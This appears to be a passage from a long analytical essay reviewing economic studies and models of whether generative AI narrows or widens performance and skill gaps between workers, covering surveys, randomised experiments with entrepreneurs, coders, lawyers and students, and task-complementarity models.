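Other occupations used AI more than their exposure predicted. Among construction equipment operators, for example, 61 per cent used it, compared with a predicted 20 per cent. Some occupations had only a few dozen respondents, so any one of these figures may be unreliable.

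### The worker's choice and the employer's

In Bick and colleagues' account, a worker uses AI for a task if the gain outweighs the obstacles to adopting it, which depend partly on the task (it may involve confidential records) and partly on the person. A low rate of use can therefore have two quite different explanations. Receptionists, for example, may not use AI because it would do little for them. Persuading them to start would then achieve little, and it would be a mistake to multiply a higher use rate by a gain measured on writers or support agents. But if the reason is that their employer forbids it or nobody has shown them how to use it, they could be missing large gains.

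Employers account for some of this gap. In the New York Fed survey, 37 per cent of workers said their workplace didn't offer AI tools and another 11 per cent said their employer prohibited them. Bick and colleagues suspect that rigid procedures and rules about confidential data hold back clerical workers especially, while workers with more freedom in how they work can experiment. Lack of interest doesn't seem to explain the education gap, because workers without a degree were willing to give up more of their pay for a job with AI training than graduates were.

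Workers in the same occupation differ widely in whether they use AI. Occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation between individual workers. Bick and colleagues also looked at more than 55,000 worker-task pairs and found that the task explained 11 per cent of the variation in whether the worker used AI for it. Adding the worker's education, race, sex and age raised this only to 13 per cent, while allowing for each worker's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44 per cent. The small increase from adding education and demographics suggests that graduates use AI more largely because their jobs include more tasks it can help with, and less because they are keener to use it on the same task, although a small increase can hide a moderate average difference.

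Bick and colleagues think that much of the individual tendency to use AI comes from learning. People who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation, out of an average of 4.7 tasks in a job. Early users may just be enthusiasts, so Bick and colleagues also looked at how commonly other people use AI for the rest of a worker's tasks. Where that rate was higher, the worker was more likely to use AI for a given task too. They estimate that using AI for all of one's other tasks, rather than none, raises the chance of using it for the remaining one by about 55 percentage points.

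The estimate assumes that enthusiasts within a broad occupation don't end up with the tasks best suited to AI, which is a strong assumption. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would disadvantage less-skilled workers. An accountant has an obvious reason to try AI, learns what it can and can't do, and then applies it to other tasks. A shelf stacker has no obvious reason to start, so may not think of the less obvious uses.

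### When stronger users gain more

The other half of the identity, the gain per user, can also favour the skilled. In the Census data that Bailey reports, 52 per cent of AI users with a bachelor's degree said it made them more productive, against 31 per cent of those with only a high-school diploma. This is compatible with the experiments in which weaker workers gained more, because the Census figures count how many people noticed a gain, not how large it was, and because graduates tend to have jobs in which AI can do more. Bailey also mentions a survey of 81,000 users by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in which workers at both ends of the pay scale reported the largest gains.

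In the experiments on writing and customer support, though, someone else had already set the problem. The writer had to produce a press release, and the agent had to answer a waiting customer. In more open-ended work, such as running a business, the worker has to decide what to ask, choose among the suggestions, and notice when the AI is wrong. Having more suggestions helps only workers who can pick a good one. Those who can't may do worse than they would without AI, as the Boston consultants did when they followed GPT-4 on the case it handled badly.

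The best evidence on who uses AI well comes from a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* by Otis, Clarke and colleagues. A random selection of the owners could ask a GPT-4 business mentor for advice over WhatsApp, while the others got a standard business guide. On average, access to the mentor had no clear effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment did 15 to 20 per cent better with it, and owners whose businesses had been doing badly did 8 to 10 per cent worse (the exact figures differ between versions of the paper). Regression to the mean can't explain this, because each group was compared with owners who had started at a similar level but didn't have the mentor.

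The entrepreneurs' conversations with the AI mentor may partly explain the losses. An early version of the paper attributed them to struggling owners asking about harder problems. Later analysis found little difference in the questions or the advice, and pointed instead to how the owners used the advice. Weaker performers were more inclined to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger ones found advice that suited their business. A price cut that makes sense for one shop can ruin another, and the AI had only the owner's description to go on. This explanation calls for some caution because it has already changed once, but the difference in performance is much firmer because it rests on random assignment.

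The experiment used a 2023 chatbot, which gave worse advice than today's. It might have recommended price cuts less readily if it had been better at prompting users for their costs. The experiment shows that AI can harm weak performers in open-ended work, but the size of the harm may well have changed.

Weaker participants in the Argentine experiment could score well by pasting in GPT-4.1's reply, because it could usually find the answer to their business problem in the report they had been given. The Kenyan shopkeepers also had business problems to solve, but they could not raise their profits by pasting in a reply.

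Debating also requires more than copying out a good answer. In *When GenAI Increases Inequality* (*Management Science*, 2026), Roldán-Monés studied students at a university debating competition and found that generative AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker debaters. A speaker has to choose arguments that will persuade the judges, then defend them against an opponent who has had time to think of objections. A chatbot's list of arguments helps with neither task unless the speaker understands them. However, student debaters are a select group, and a competition rewards outperforming others more directly than most jobs do.

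The evidence on programmers covers far more people but is less tightly controlled. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, analysed more than 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They trained a classifier to estimate whether AI wrote a given piece of code, and used it to track each developer's reliance on AI over time. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. The researchers estimate that this raised the number of contributions developers made per quarter by 3.6 per cent.

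Less experienced developers used AI for about 37 per cent of their code, against 27 per cent for experienced ones. This reverses the pattern in the surveys, where the less educated used AI less. Yet the rise in output came from the experienced developers, who also branched out more readily into unfamiliar areas of programming, while early-career developers showed no significant gain. A group's higher rate of use therefore does not prove that its average gain is higher.

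These results seem to conflict with the three company experiments, in which a coding assistant helped less experienced developers more. One possible reason is that companies give junior developers tasks that a senior colleague has already defined, whereas people on GitHub often choose what to build. Another is that Daniotti and colleagues couldn't assign AI at random. They compared the same developers at different times, and beginners may use AI most in the months when their work is hardest. Contributions are also a crude measure of output, since one may fix a typing error and another may add a major feature. The company experiments are better evidence of how AI affects developers doing assigned work, but they provide little evidence about developers who choose their own projects.

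*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), once cited in this debate, can't count as evidence either way on whether skilled workers gain most from AI. The paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had nearly doubled the output of the best scientists at a large materials-science laboratory while doing little for the bottom third. It attributed the difference to top scientists' ability to tell which of the AI's suggested materials were worth testing. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor, who had both praised the paper, also disowned it. Some earlier articles and reviews still cite it, so claims that AI favours top scientists are worth tracing back to their source.

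### Why judgement can matter more than skill at the task

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model how AI can narrow or widen gaps between workers. They separate implementation skill, such as drafting a text or doing a calculation, from judgement. AI can replace implementation skill, which helps people who lack it, but it often makes judgement more valuable.

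One form of judgement is spotting something worth doing, which they call opportunity judgment. Imagine a designer who improves a product again and again. In each round, the designer spots a possible improvement with probability *γ*, and carrying it out is worth *M* after subtracting the cost of the effort. The work ends the first time the designer can't think of anything to improve. The expected value of the whole process, *V*, therefore satisfies *V* = *γ*(*M* + *V*), which gives

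*V* = *γM* / (1 − *γ*).

A designer with a *γ* of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and a designer with a *γ* of 0.8 makes four. If a tool raises *M* from 10 to 15 for both, the first designer's work rises in value from 10 to 15 and the second's from 40 to 60. Each gains 50 per cent, so the second designer's work is still worth four times as much as the first's, but the difference in value grows from 30 to 45.

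Now suppose that the designer with fewer ideas is also worse at carrying them out, so that this designer's *M* starts at only 4, and that the tool again raises *M* to 15 for both designers. The value of the weaker designer's work rises from 4 to 15, while the stronger designer's still rises from 40 to 60. The stronger designer's work goes from being worth ten times as much to four times as much, because the tool has made up for the weaker designer's poor implementation. The absolute gap still grows, from 36 to 45, because the stronger designer has more ideas to use the tool on. An experiment that gives everyone the same single task would detect the help with implementation but miss most of the advantage in ideas, since participants have no chance to look for further improvements.

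The other form of judgment is knowing what to do once the situation is clear. Agrawal and colleagues call this payoff judgment and give the example of a doctor who has to find a treatment after making a diagnosis. AI improves the diagnosis, and a better diagnosis is worth more to a doctor who can act on it. But such a doctor already had more reason to diagnose carefully, and so may have less to gain from AI.

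In a made-up example, a correct treatment is worth 100 and treating the wrong disease is worth minus 50. The doctor with better judgement can identify a treatment for 90 per cent of diagnoses, and the other doctor for 40 per cent. Without AI, the first puts more effort into diagnosis and is right 85 per cent of the time, while the second is right 70 per cent of the time. With AI, both put in less effort but are right 93 and 91 per cent of the time, respectively. The expected value of treatment rises by 10.8 for the first doctor and by 12.6 for the second. The doctor with weaker judgement therefore gains more in results, but the one with better judgement saves more effort and could still gain more in welfare.

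The model explains how AI can narrow the gap between workers in some kinds of work and not others, but it can predict the effect in a particular job only if researchers measure judgement separately from implementation, and few studies do. AI may also help with judgement. The designer example holds *γ* fixed, but a chatbot can suggest what to improve. If its suggestions also raised the weaker designer's *γ* from 0.5 to 0.8, the two designers would end up level.

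Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tried to measure something close to judgement, which they call AI Interaction Competence: the ability to write precise requests, check the answers and refine them. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to study for at least three hours a day for three days. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The rest could use textbooks, videos, other people or anything else except such chatbots. Everyone took an exam before and after.

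Students with ChatGPT did better on average, but the gains were very uneven. Competence with AI predicted who would gain, while grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not. Students who were less competent with AI gained little or even did worse. If that holds more widely, AI may change how workers rank rather than simply help the strong or the weak. Some people who were mediocre without AI may overtake colleagues who were better at the job but are poor at using it.

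It's too early to rely on this. The students rated their own competence in a survey before the experiment, and people aren't very good at rating themselves. Anand and Idan assigned ChatGPT at random but couldn't assign competence, which may go along with curiosity or patience. The students were also learning about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, so familiarity with chatbots could have helped in ways that it wouldn't in chemistry or law. Anand and Idan did find that results became less spread out when they gave novices a map of the essential topics and the order in which to study them. This suggests that at least part of the difficulty was probably that novices didn't know what to ask about next.

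## Why the gap can narrow and then widen as AI improves

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) shows that in a job with two tasks, AI can narrow the gap between workers while it is still worse than the best of them, and then widen it once it is better than everyone. In the simple model where workers submit the better of two drafts, the gap would instead vanish once AI wrote better than the best worker, because everyone would submit the AI's draft. But few jobs consist of a single task. A consultant, for example, analyses a client's figures and then has to persuade the client to act on them, and software that does the analysis perfectly won't make an unpersuasive consultant more convincing.

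### A job with two tasks

In the basic version of their model, a worker's output *Y* depends on the worker's skill in each task, *L*₁ and *L*₂:

*Y* = √(*L*₁ × *L*₂).

The tasks are complementary, meaning that an improvement in one is worth more to a worker who is good at the other. Now suppose AI can do task 1 at quality *A*. Workers hand the task over only if the AI is better at it than they are, so output becomes

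*Y* = √(max(*L*₁, *A*) × *L*₂).

In this example, a strong worker has skills of 3 and 6, and a weak worker has skills of 1 and 2. The table shows their output as AI gets better at task 1.

| Quality of AI on task 1 | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Absolute gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.24 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
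| 6 | 6.00 | 3.46 | 2.54 | 1.73 |
| 9 | 7.35 | 4.24 | 3.11 | 1.73 |

Until the AI's quality reaches 3, only the weak worker benefits from it, so the gap shrinks. Above 3, both workers use it and are equally good at task 1. But the strong worker is still three times as good at task 2, so each further improvement adds more to the strong worker's output than to the weak worker's. The absolute gap returns to its original size at a quality of about 7.5 and keeps growing after that.

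Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the absolute gap. The ratio gap falls to √(6/2), or 1.73, and stays there, so a researcher who reported ratios would see the narrowing but not the widening. This depends on how easily skill in one task can make up for a lack of it in the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In the square-root formula the elasticity is 1. Benzell and Myers also give a more general formula,

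*Y* = [(*L*₁^*ρ* + *L*₂^*ρ*) / 2]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/elasticity.

With an elasticity of 0.25, the ratio in this example falls from 3 to 1.57 when the AI's quality is 3, but rises to 2.76 when it is 9. Task 2 now limits the weak worker so much that improving the AI from 3 to 9 raises this worker's output by only 9 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the strong worker.

An elasticity that low may be realistic in some jobs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated 0.25 for software development in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, because human effort at later stages, such as reviewing code, limits what AI can add. Developers who adopted interactive coding agents wrote 741 per cent more lines of code but released only 20 per cent more finished versions of their software. The estimate describes successive stages of production, not two skills within one person, so it only weakly suggests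 that the square-root formula may understate the ratio gap.

### When workers are good at different things

The strong worker in the table was better at both tasks. Suppose instead that the strong worker has skills of 3 and 1, and the weak worker has skills of 1 and 2. Their outputs without AI are 1.73 and 1.41. If AI takes over task 2, the strong worker benefits first, because they are worse at that task than the weak worker. An AI of quality 2 raises the strong worker's output to 2.45 and leaves the weak worker's unchanged, so the absolute gap grows from 0.32 to 1.04. At a quality of 9, the outputs are 5.20 and 3.00, and the gap is 2.20. The gap never narrows, and the ratio of their outputs also rises, from 1.22 to 1.73.

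If AI takes over task 1 instead, the weak worker benefits first, draws level with the strong worker when the AI's quality reaches 1.5, and then moves ahead. At a quality of about 2.1, the absolute gap is as large as it was without AI, but with the workers' positions reversed. A manager who looked only at the spread of output would miss this reversal, so Benzell and Myers stress the importance of following individual workers over time.

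AI can also improve at both tasks. Once it is better than everyone at both, each worker produces √(*A*₁ × *A*₂) and the gap disappears. But uneven progress can keep the gap open for a long time. In the first example, an AI of quality 9 on task 1 alone leaves a gap of 3.11. If it can also do task 2 at a quality of 4, the gap falls to 1.35, and at a quality of 6 it falls to zero. Benzell and Myers conclude that balanced progress across tasks is the quickest way to equal output, but they add that output becomes equal only if AI can do every task. Most jobs include some tasks that AI can't do, and workers' skills at those tasks will determine the remaining gap.

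### Why most experiments find a narrowing

Benzell and Myers list ten studies of how AI affects the gap between stronger and weaker workers in the same job. The gap narrowed in seven studies, which covered advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened in the other three, which covered investment analysis, running a business and debating. The customer support and taxi driving studies were natural experiments, and the other eight were randomised trials.

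In June 2025, *The Economist* took the newer studies to mean that high performers benefit far more when tasks are complex. Benzell and Myers think this misidentifies the cause. In their model, the result depends on how good the AI is relative to the particular workers and on whether workers who are good at one task tend to be good at the other (the correlation between their skills). It does not depend on the difficulty of the work or the general level of the workforce. The list gives some support to this view, since legal work and consulting are not simple.

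Their explanation for the seven cases where the gap narrowed is that the AI was better than the weaker workers but not the best ones, and that people who are good at one kind of mental work are usually good at others. Earlier studies support the claim about skills, with a correlation of about 0.7 between mathematical and verbal skills, on a scale where 1 means that the two always go together and −1 that they always run in opposite directions. Correlations between cognitive and social skills were roughly 0.1 to 0.7. But manual skills had correlations of −0.4 to 0.1 with cognitive skills and −0.4 to −0.6 with social skills. Results from office work may therefore be a poor guide to the trades. An AI that diagnoses electrical faults might most help electricians with excellent manual skills and mediocre diagnostic skills, some of whom could already be the best in the firm.

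Benzell and Myers also calculated the correlation between maths and verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, for 1,618 workers. It was 0.61 overall, but it approached 0.8 in some fields, including food preparation and cleaning, and was only about 0.3 to 0.5 in others, such as legal services. They found no industry or occupation where it was negative. However, SAT scores are a rough proxy for skills at work, so we can't infer from them whether the support agents who are best at diagnosing a software fault are also the best at calming an angry customer.

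Skills at two tasks can also be positively correlated in the population but negatively correlated inside a firm. Suppose four workers have skills at tasks 1 and 2 of (8, 6), (6, 8), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Across all four, the people who are good at one task are good at the other. But if a successful firm hires the two best and a struggling firm gets the other two, the worker in each firm who is better at task 1 is worse at task 2. This happens because each firm has hired people with the same overall output, so a worker who is better at one task must be worse at the other.

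To formalise this, Benzell and Myers use the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, in which a firm's output is the product of its workers' outputs. One poor worker then drags down everybody else's work, so it pays to group the best workers together. If the sorting is perfect, the correlation inside each firm is

−exp(−*σ*²(1 − *r*)/2),

where *r* is the correlation in the population and *σ*² is the variance of skill, both measured in logarithms. For example, if *r* is 0.6 and *σ*² is 1, the correlation within firms is −0.82.

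Real firms sort workers much less neatly than this. With perfect sorting, colleagues would all produce the same amount and AI would have no gap to narrow, but the best support agents were clearly better than the worst. The more random the hiring, the closer the correlation inside a firm is to the correlation in the population. The experiments also give little sign that sorting has reversed the result so far. AI narrowed the gap in the studies of support agents, developers and consultants, who worked inside firms, and widened it among Kenyan business owners and student debaters, who did not.

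The model has two explanations for a widening gap. Workers who are strong at one task may be weak at another, or the AI may already be better than the strong workers at the task it takes over. Unless researchers measure workers' skill in each task and compare it with the AI's before the experiment, anyone can choose whichever explanation fits the result. Neither can explain why AI harmed the struggling business owners in Kenya, because the model assumes that workers who are better off without AI don't use it, so AI can never lower anyone's output.

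### When workers misjudge the AI

Benzell and Myers admit that this assumption about when workers use AI is strong. It fails when workers trust a bad answer, as the Boston consultants did, but it can also fail when the answer is good.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 AI models or no AI. On the analytical and writing tasks, people without AI scored an average of 3.52 out of 7. Merali also had the models do these tasks alone, and the best ones averaged more than 6. Under Benzell and Myers's formula, anyone using one of those models should have scored at least as high. But people with AI averaged about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong. They improved the weaker models' drafts and made the stronger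 models' drafts worse, even though a grade of 5 or above would have doubled their pay. Each year of progress in the models did reduce the time people took per task by about 8 per cent.

One possible reason is that participants described the tasks to the AI less fully than Merali did. Merali's interpretation is that people changed the AI's work to be closer to their own standard. If that is right, a skill gap could survive even on a task that AI does better than everyone, because stronger workers have higher standards. Merali's main results don't compare workers by skill, so they can't show whether this happened. In 2025, Merali registered a trial of sixteen models that includes solicitors and software engineers. One of its questions is how automation and skill bias are linked.

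Workers may also differ in how well they can check what the AI produces. Suppose that AI fails at one task in ten, and that redoing a failed task is worth $10 but takes effort that a worker values at $4. A worker who can spot the failures redoes only those and gains $6 each time. A worker who can't spot them would spend $4 of effort on every task for an expected benefit of $1, so they redo nothing. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) builds a model on this difference, in which only high-skilled workers can verify AI output and they end up putting in more effort than others. Because effort also affects how skills develop in the model, the workforce gradually splits into a high-skilled and a low-skilled group with few people in between. This would hurt medium-skilled workers in a way that the two-task formula doesn't capture. However, the result depends on the ability to check AI rising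 with skill at the job, and Anand and Idan's experiment with students gives some reason to doubt that it does.

Benzell and Myers hold the job and the workforce fixed, as the experiments do. Lichtinger objects in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that such experiments reveal little about juniors and seniors, who usually do different tasks. The objection matters most when workers have opposite strengths, because an employer can then divide the work between them. If AI takes over task 1, the person who specialised in it may have nothing left to do, even though the two-task formula implies that this person benefits.

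### Have better models already changed the pattern?

As of 2026, the best AI models outperform many specialists on tasks where GPT-4 outperformed only novices. If the economic model is right, the catching-up phase should be ending on those tasks, and further improvements in AI should add most to the output of people who are good at the rest of the job. In a revised version of their paper, Benzell and Myers (2026) report that the gap narrows and then widens in many of the cases they study.

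The cleanest test would be to repeat an early experiment with a much stronger AI while keeping the tasks and the measure of skill the same. Nobody seems to have published one with a 2026 model. The experiment by Cruces and colleagues appeared in 2026 but used GPT-4.1, which was already several months old when they ran it.

The evidence for the catching-up phase is better. Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), which has the same title as the 2025 paper, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no AI. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time per task by 21.1 per cent for translators who had been slow on a first, unaided text, but by only 4.9 per cent for those who had been fast. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain this, since slow translators should then have sped up equally whichever model they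 got. The two-task model predicts this result when AI is improving but hasn't yet overtaken the best workers. The most powerful model tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024.

Demirer and colleagues' study comes closest to following the same kind of work into the era of AI agents. They compared GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, and counted commits, which are saved bundles of changes to code. They studied three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which carry out a whole task alone. The percentages in the table are their estimates for the least and most active quarters of developers. Multiplying each percentage by that group's average output before adoption gives the approximate number of extra commits.

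| Tool | Gain, least active | Gain, most active | Extra commits a week, least active | Extra commits a week, most active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 85% | 21% | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Interactive agents | 217% | 62% | 0.9 | 12.8 |
| Autonomous agents | 105% | 7% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The less active developers gained more in percentage terms from every tool, so the ratio gap was still narrowing with the newer ones. But the absolute gap widened with each tool, by far the most with interactive agents. This fits the later rows of the two-task example better than the earlier ones, where the weak worker gained more in absolute terms too. But it is weak evidence for the model, because the developers chose whether to adopt the tools and because activity isn't the same as skill. Somebody who makes one commit every two weeks may be a beginner, or an expert whose main work is elsewhere.

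Another study of programmers suggests that agents favour experienced developers, unlike autocomplete. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites research by Sarkar (2026) in which experienced developers accepted more of the code that agents wrote, whereas less experienced developers accepted more of the code from autocomplete. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an extra 6.6 years of experience went with a 6 per cent higher rate of acceptance. Experienced developers may be better at specifying what they want, a task that remains when AI writes the code. Still, accepting more code doesn't prove that they gained more from it.

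Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides more direct evidence on which skills still matter. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. If writing code is task 1 and understanding the problem is task 2, AI had taken over most of task 1. A background in programming made little difference, as expected from the model. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations achieved a verified success (one backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests) 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else.

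Knowledge of the subject mattered more. Novices achieved a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people at intermediate level or above. Anthropic compared sessions that involved similar work of similar value, but Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so users who merely sounded knowledgeable may have scored higher on both. In the two-task formula, output keeps rising with skill at the task AI can't do, but in these sessions intermediates and experts had similar success rates, so a working knowledge of the subject brought most of the benefit. If that holds in other jobs, the remaining gap will mainly be between novices and everyone else, and medium-skilled workers will end up close to the top.

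## What workers can do when the AI is taken away

People usually become good at a job by doing it, so whether novices catch up permanently depends on what they learn while working with AI. Most of the gains described so far are in performance with AI, or what a worker and a tool produce together. Retained skill is what the worker can do alone afterwards. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI performs, what remains?* that the two should be measured separately, since one can rise while the other falls. They also distinguish between deskilling, in which people lose a skill, and never-skilling, in which they never acquire it. Novices mainly risk never-skilling.

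What workers can do without AI can affect their pay even if they always have AI to hand. Suppose a support agent resolves 1.8 issues an hour alone and 2.4 with the company's assistant, and a new recruit with the same assistant soon reaches 2.3. If the agent asks for a raise, the employer would lose only 0.1 issues an hour by hiring the recruit instead. A rival company without such a tool would get only 1.8 issues an hour from the agent. In the customer-support study, the assistant had learned from the company's own chats, so agents who left couldn't take it with them. An agent who had absorbed its advice and could resolve 2.2 issues an hour alone would have a much stronger case for a raise or for a better offer elsewhere.

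Retained skill also matters for checking AI's work. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, points out that reviewing a legal document takes expertise that junior lawyers used to develop by drafting. An experienced attorney notices that an AI-written memo has missed an important precedent because somebody once corrected her for the same mistake. A junior who starts out reviewing AI drafts lacks that experience, and good drafts can hide the problem until the junior has to work without AI or train somebody else.

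### The patent-lawyer trial

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of retained skill in a real profession. The study followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. A patent's claims define what the patent protects, and lawyers need years of supervised practice to write claims that hold up in court.

According to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, the researchers randomly gave 90 of the 133 patent lawyers InFlow, an unreleased Google writing assistant that could rewrite passages, look for inconsistencies and comment on a draft. The other 43 kept working with their usual legal software. After about 10 days and again after about 90, everyone drafted part of a patent from notes and drawings of an imaginary invention, and lawyers in the first group could use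 InFlow. At 90 days, everyone also took a "redlining" test without AI, in which they corrected a draft full of errors and commented on its strengths and weaknesses. The test imitated how patent lawyers check each other's drafts for words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects.

Two attorneys from another firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. Lawyers with at least seven years' experience counted as senior.

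| Test | AI allowed | Lawyers given InFlow | Lawyers not given it | Average gain from having InFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, day 10 | InFlow group only | 70 | 35 | 0.34 SD |
| Draft, day 90 | InFlow group only | 67 | 31 | 0.38 SD |
| Redlining, day 90, senior lawyers | Nobody | 45 | 22 | 0.45 SD |
| Redlining, day 90, junior lawyers | Nobody | 17 | 7 | None |

With AI, juniors' drafts improved more than seniors', as in most of the earlier experiments. Without it, seniors who had been using InFlow did better on average than seniors who had not, but there was no such gain among juniors. *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research blog post by Autor and Rodchenko, reports more strong scores and more weak ones among the juniors with InFlow. Lichtenberg quotes Autor's conclusion that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only lawyers who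 already had a good mental model of the work improved their underlying skills.

A sample of 24 juniors, only seven of whom had worked without InFlow, is too small to support that conclusion. If scores within each group have an SD of about 1, the group sizes alone imply a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.5 SD for the seniors and ±0.9 SD for the juniors. The juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained and still have shown no clear effect. The margin for the difference between the two groups' gains is about ±1 SD. Adjusting for the lawyers' backgrounds could reduce these margins, but probably not enough to establish that AI widened the gap in skill.

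*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the study's registration, set out a more ambitious plan, with up to 350 participants and redlining tests in both rounds. A redlining test in the first round would have let the researchers measure each lawyer's progress, instead of relying on random assignment to make two small groups equally good at the start. According to the registration, Google wanted new users for its product and recruiting participants was difficult, which helps explain why so few lawyers worked without InFlow.

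The seniors' gain also calls for caution because an AI had generated the faulty draft in the redlining test. Lawyers who had spent three months correcting AI drafts may have learned to recognise the mistakes AI typically makes, which is useful but narrower than better legal judgement.

Lichtenberg reports that Google, which supplied InFlow, also ran the study, paid its direct costs and employed all six of Autor's co-authors, and that the law firms all had patent-drafting relationships with the company. Google's representatives described the paper as independent research that Autor did as part of a fellowship there. Google has an obvious interest in finding that AI makes professionals better, so the juniors' result is at least not the one it would have wanted.

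### Learning something new with AI

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked Boston Consulting Group consultants to do work outside their training, whereas the patent lawyers were doing familiar work. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute data-science tasks involving coding, statistics and prediction. Most had no coding experience. A randomly chosen group got ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in using it. The others got the same amount of training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar public resources. The researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone.

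ChatGPT raised consultants' scores by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, on a scale based on the average performance of professional data scientists. With ChatGPT, consultants who already knew some coding matched the data scientists on the coding and statistics tasks. But when consultants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did no better than those who hadn't. They were also worse at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, which would be a handicap even for workers who still had access to it.

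Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while it is on. But three hours is a short time to learn data science by any method, so the experiment can't show what people would learn from months of such work. Many participants also seem to have dropped out. According to the paper's introduction, 986 people took part and 487 submitted work, though the abstract gives the number of consultants as 573.

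In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found that programmers learned less with AI than without it. They asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code for use in other programs. Riva and colleagues report that developers with an AI assistant scored about 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people the true effect could be between about 0.2 and 1.3.

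Engineer's Codex's *AI Analysis*, a blog post, makes the fair objection that the quiz came straight after a 35-minute tutorial, so it measured what people had just absorbed rather than the skill they would develop over months. The post also objects that the quiz had no questions on writing code and tested things that people without AI had practised more, such as reading unfamiliar code and debugging. But developers need these skills to check code written by AI, so practising them less is a real disadvantage.

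AI may also affect how long people keep trying. Riva and colleagues describe experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which 1,222 people solved short arithmetic and reading problems. Some had an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then lost it. They then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it, especially if they had been asking for answers rather than hints. Ten minutes is too short to lose arithmetic skills, so this can't be ordinary deskilling. Riva and colleagues suggest that people may have lost motivation or needed time to adjust. Giving up sooner would slow learning if it became a habit, but the experiments were too short to show whether that happens.

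Experienced workers could lose skills they already have, although the best-known evidence for this is weak. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors whose clinics introduced an AI system to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) note that only 19 doctors took part and that the patients examined before and after the system was introduced differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, which should have fallen if the doctors had become less skilled, didn't fall significantly. The system also wasn't generative AI, so the result might not apply to chatbots.

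### When people do learn

In other studies, people kept what they had gained with AI, or learned more with it than without it. The support agents kept part of their speed when the software crashed, and in the Argentine experiment people who had used the assistant did no worse in the follow-up. How well people do without AI seems to depend partly on how much of the thinking they still do when they use it.

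The best evidence comes from an experiment by Riva and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students, because it compared two versions of a GPT-4 maths tutor. Compared with students who never had the tutor, those who could ask it for anything got 48 per cent better grades in practice sessions but did 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this loss. In physics, undergraduates learned more in less time from an AI tutor designed to make them work through the material themselves than from a good classroom lesson.

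Ordinary chatbots can also help people learn. Reyes reports a randomised experiment in which university students learned more with generative AI, spending less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. Riva and colleagues put the gain at 0.27 SD on a test without AI, and it persisted a week later. Students who had asked the AI to explain concepts also wrote better essays without its help a week later, while those who had used it to generate text lost the improvement as soon as they had to write alone. Shen and Tamkin's developers also learned more if they asked conceptual questions. In both studies, however, people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

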